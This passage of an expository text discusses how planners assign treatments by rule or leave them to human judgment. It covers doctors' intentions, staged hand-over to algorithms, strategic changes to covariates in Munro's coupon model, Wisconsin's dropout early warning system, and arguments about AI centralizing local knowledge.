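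The rule works only if doctors keep forming intentions as they did in the data. If a doctor learns that the hospital reverses her decisions for patients over 70, she may start to decide differently, and the hospital would then reverse good decisions. Stensrud and colleagues suggest asking her what she would have done before she saw the results, although she may find that hard to answer.

They also see a reversal as a warning that something is wrong with current care. Their example is Ignaz Semmelweis, a 19th-century physician who noticed that more women died of childbed fever in prestigious teaching wards than elsewhere. Doctors were coming to those wards from autopsies without washing their hands. The lasting remedy was for doctors to wash their hands, which was better than sending the women to other wards.

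A hospital can also leave the decision with the doctor. Before she decides, it tells her whether the data for this kind of patient support whichever treatment she intends or favour one treatment regardless. *Blessing from Human-AI Interaction* (2022) argues similarly that a person who sees a machine's recommendation before deciding, and makes the best use of it, can do better than the person or the machine alone. In practice people often don't make the best use of it. A 2021 review by Hemmer and colleagues found 53 articles that compared people, an algorithm, and people helped by the algorithm on the same task, and the people with help did best in only 16 of them.

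### Handing over later

Asking doctors what they intend to do is harder when treatment involves a series of decisions. Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud (2026), in *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes*, point out that a doctor who cannot act on her intention has little reason to think it through. Her answers may become even less reliable after the algorithm has overruled her several times.

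One proposal is to leave the doctor in charge at first and switch to a rule later, at a time that depends on each patient's history and on the doctor's decisions so far. Early in treatment, the doctor may notice frailty or side effects that nobody records. Later, the records include how the patient has responded, so the rule can use more information. The options include never switching and switching at the start, so the best policy of this kind can't do worse than the doctor or the rule alone.

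A 1998 trial of anticoagulant dosing, run by Poller and colleagues, came close to this arrangement. Doctors chose the doses for 79% of patients in the computer group for the first three weeks, until the computer had enough history for the clinicians to trust it. The computer group's clotting measurements stayed closer to the target than those of patients whose doctors set the doses throughout. That comparison does not show whether the early weeks under a doctor helped.

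Finding the best time to switch requires an unusual trial design. For a single decision, a planner can combine an ordinary trial with records of what doctors did, but Laurendeau and colleagues prove that this is not enough for a series of decisions. One design that works uses a lottery to move patients from ordinary care into a randomized trial at different times. With K yes-or-no decisions and no covariates, it has 2^(K+1) − 1 arms instead of the usual 2^K, or 7 instead of 4 for two decisions and 63 instead of 32 for five.

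### When people change their covariates

The case for treating every group with a positive conditional effect assumes that people's covariates do not depend on the rule. But a household that knows how a proxy means test works could move its livestock to a neighbour's field before the official arrives. Munro (2022), in *Learning to Personalize Treatments When Agents Are Strategic*, studies what a planner should do when people change their covariates in response to the rule.

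In Munro's main example, the planner is an online shop that wants to give coupons only to customers who would not buy without one. Half of the customers are regular buyers, who bring in $10 of profit without a coupon and $5 with one. The other half are reluctant customers, who never buy without a coupon but buy 75% of the time with one, for an average profit of $3.75. The shop can't see which type a customer is, only whether they leave an item in the online basket for a few minutes. Reluctant customers always do this, and regular buyers do it only if they hope for a coupon.

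Let d be the chance that a customer who waits gets a coupon. The coupon saves a regular buyer $5, so waiting is worth $5 × d. The bother of waiting costs regular buyers between $0 and $10, spread evenly, so a share d/2 of them wait. Average profit per customer is then

5 + 1.875d − 1.25d².

The second term is the profit from reluctant customers. The third is what the shop loses on regular buyers who wait and get a coupon they did not need.

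| Chance of a coupon after waiting | Regular buyers who wait | Average effect of a coupon among all who wait | Profit per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | $3.75 | $5.00 |
| 75% | 38% | $1.36 | $5.70 |
| 100% | 50% | $0.83 | $5.63 |

Even when everyone who waits gets a coupon, the average effect among them is positive, so the usual rule would keep treating them all. The shop does better with a lottery that gives coupons to three quarters of them, because treating a larger share draws into the group people whom the treatment makes less profitable. A lottery within a group can't help when covariates are fixed, because the share treated then doesn't affect who is in the group.

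The lottery recovers little of what the shop loses to this behaviour. If nobody changed their behaviour, giving a coupon to everyone who waits would yield $6.88 per customer. It actually yields $5.63, and the lottery adds only eight cents. In a version with a continuous covariate, profit falls from $5.72 to $5.49 when customers respond to the rule, and randomizing raises it to $5.55.

Changed behaviour can also help the planner. In another of Munro's examples, a firm offers a product upgrade to customers who have passed a certification course. The upgrade suits experts and annoys beginners. Only experts ever take the course, and the offer raises the share of them who do from half to three quarters. The firm therefore reaches more of the customers the upgrade suits, and it should make the offer to everyone who passes. When people change their covariates to get a treatment, the planner has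 no reason to discourage them if the average effect among them is positive. If that effect is negative and large enough, a simple cutoff is no longer the best rule.

An ordinary trial can't reveal any of this, because it assigns treatment at random, so people have no reason to change their covariates. The shop's trial would correctly find an effect of $3.75 among customers who wait, but that figure would fall once coupons depended on waiting. Munro proposes trying a series of rules on successive batches of people, using the results to choose each new rule. This doesn't require a theory of how people respond, but every change of rule takes effort, and people need time to notice it. A poverty programme that revises its rules every few years could not learn much this way.

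Munro ran an experiment with online workers and found that targeting a valuable treatment on their behaviour changed the conditional effects. This confirms the mechanism but is little guide to how common such behaviour is in a welfare office. Daniel Björkegren and colleagues took a different approach in 2020, randomly varying the weight a formula gave to each characteristic to learn how people would respond, and then working out the best formula. Related theory by Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik recommends giving less weight to characteristics that people can easily change. A planner who knows which characteristics these are can do this without a lottery, which officials may find easier to defend. A well-designed menu, like the one for step targets in Coimbatore, is another way to guard against people changing their behaviour to qualify.

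### An accurate warning system in Wisconsin

A rule can also achieve less than hoped even when nobody manipulates it and its predictions are good. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran the Dropout Early Warning System, which used more than 40 characteristics to predict whether each middle-school pupil would finish high school on time. Counsellors could look up the scores online. The department advised schools to attend to high-risk pupils first but did not require them to.

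Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) evaluated the system in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, using nearly a decade of data on more than 200,000 pupils. The predictions were accurate, with about 97% of pupils labelled low-risk graduating on time, compared with 70% of those labelled high-risk.

Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the label helped by comparing pupils whose scores fell just on either side of a cut-off between risk categories. These pupils are nearly alike, but only those on one side get the higher-risk label, so a jump in graduation at the cut-off is an effect of the label. The label raised a pupil's chance of graduating on time by an estimated 5%, with a 95% interval from −2% to 12%. The result was no clearer in schools that used the system actively. The estimate applies only to pupils near a cut-off, so it can't rule out larger benefits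 for those at the highest risk.

One likely reason for the weak result is that labelling pupils does not in itself help them. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), schools got no prescriptive guidelines on how to act on the scores, and nobody systematically recorded what they did. The scores also measured need rather than how much a pupil would gain from tutoring or counselling.

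Another reason Perdomo and colleagues give is that schools may not have needed individual scores. Wisconsin's school districts are highly segregated, and within a school, graduation depended only weakly on the recorded characteristics of individual pupils. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. Perdomo and colleagues argue that directing help to pupils in struggling schools and districts would have raised graduation as much as using the individual scores. Perdomo told The Markup (2023), a news site that investigates technology, that this would also be "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes".

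That argument assumes that help works equally well for every pupil who is not already very likely to graduate. If tutoring helped some kinds of pupil much more than others, individual data could still be valuable, but to use the data the state would need estimates of how much tutoring helps each kind. Perdomo and colleagues also warn against applying their findings to places with a different social geography, such as New York City.

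Randomized trials of other early warning systems have found similarly modest effects. In one trial, with 73 schools and about 38,000 pupils in three Midwestern states, chronic absence fell slightly after a year, but suspensions and low grades did not. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results. Both trials were short, and many schools in the larger one struggled to put the system into practice.

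### Can AI turn local knowledge into data?

In 1945, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could run an economy well, because the knowledge this requires is scattered among people who each know their own circumstances. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that powerful AI weakens this objection in two ways. AI can turn what people know into data that a central office can copy, for example by learning experts' methods from transcripts of their work. It also lets one office process much more information.

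Their model asks whether a headquarters or its local managers should own a firm's assets, since ownership affects how much effort each side puts in. If the managers' knowledge can't be transferred, local ownership is better. Once it can, central ownership is sure to be better if

λ > (N / K) × (1 + α(N + 1) / (N − 1)).

Here N is the number of identical managers, and K is the number whose assets headquarters can coordinate. λ is how many times more valuable effort becomes when headquarters coordinates it, and α is the fraction of that effort's uncoordinated value that a manager could realize alone. With ten managers and α = 0.2, λ has to exceed about 2.5 if headquarters can coordinate the assets of five managers, but only about 1.2 if it can coordinate those of all ten.

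Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point to firms that have already centralized, such as the bakery chain Mrs. Fields Cookies, which in the 1980s used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Such cases show that firms took decisions away from local managers, but they don't show how much useful local knowledge the firms lost.

For a planner who assigns treatments, the equivalent would be moving information from z to x. An AI system might turn a caseworker's interview notes into covariates, such as the applicant's motivation or a cousin's offer of work. The planner would still have to learn how effects vary with these covariates, which requires data on treated and untreated people, including records of their interviews. Applicants might also change what they said if they knew that the interview determined their treatment.

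Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that their argument has limits, because rare situations leave little data to learn from, some decisions can't wait for a distant office, and laws may require a human to decide. They expect these exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy.

Goldfarb's published comment, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, objects that knowledge can also flow the other way, from the centre to individuals. The head office of a restaurant chain knows much about marketing and supply that its franchisees do not. With AI, a local owner could forecast demand without the head office. By the same reasoning, a doctor or patient could use AI to get the planner's statistical knowledge and combine it with what only they know, which would strengthen the case for letting them choose. Which effect is larger depends partly on how widely available the best systems are, and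 Goldfarb expects AI to spread quickly.

Two theoretical papers raise doubts about relying on central AI for knowledge. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues model AI systems that learn from people's beliefs and feed the results back to them. In their model, replacing several specialized local systems with a single global one makes learning worse on at least one topic. In the model of *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, people who work out what suits their own circumstances also add a little to what everyone knows. AI recommendations replace some of that effort, so people might have less private information to offer a planner who relied on AI to collect it.
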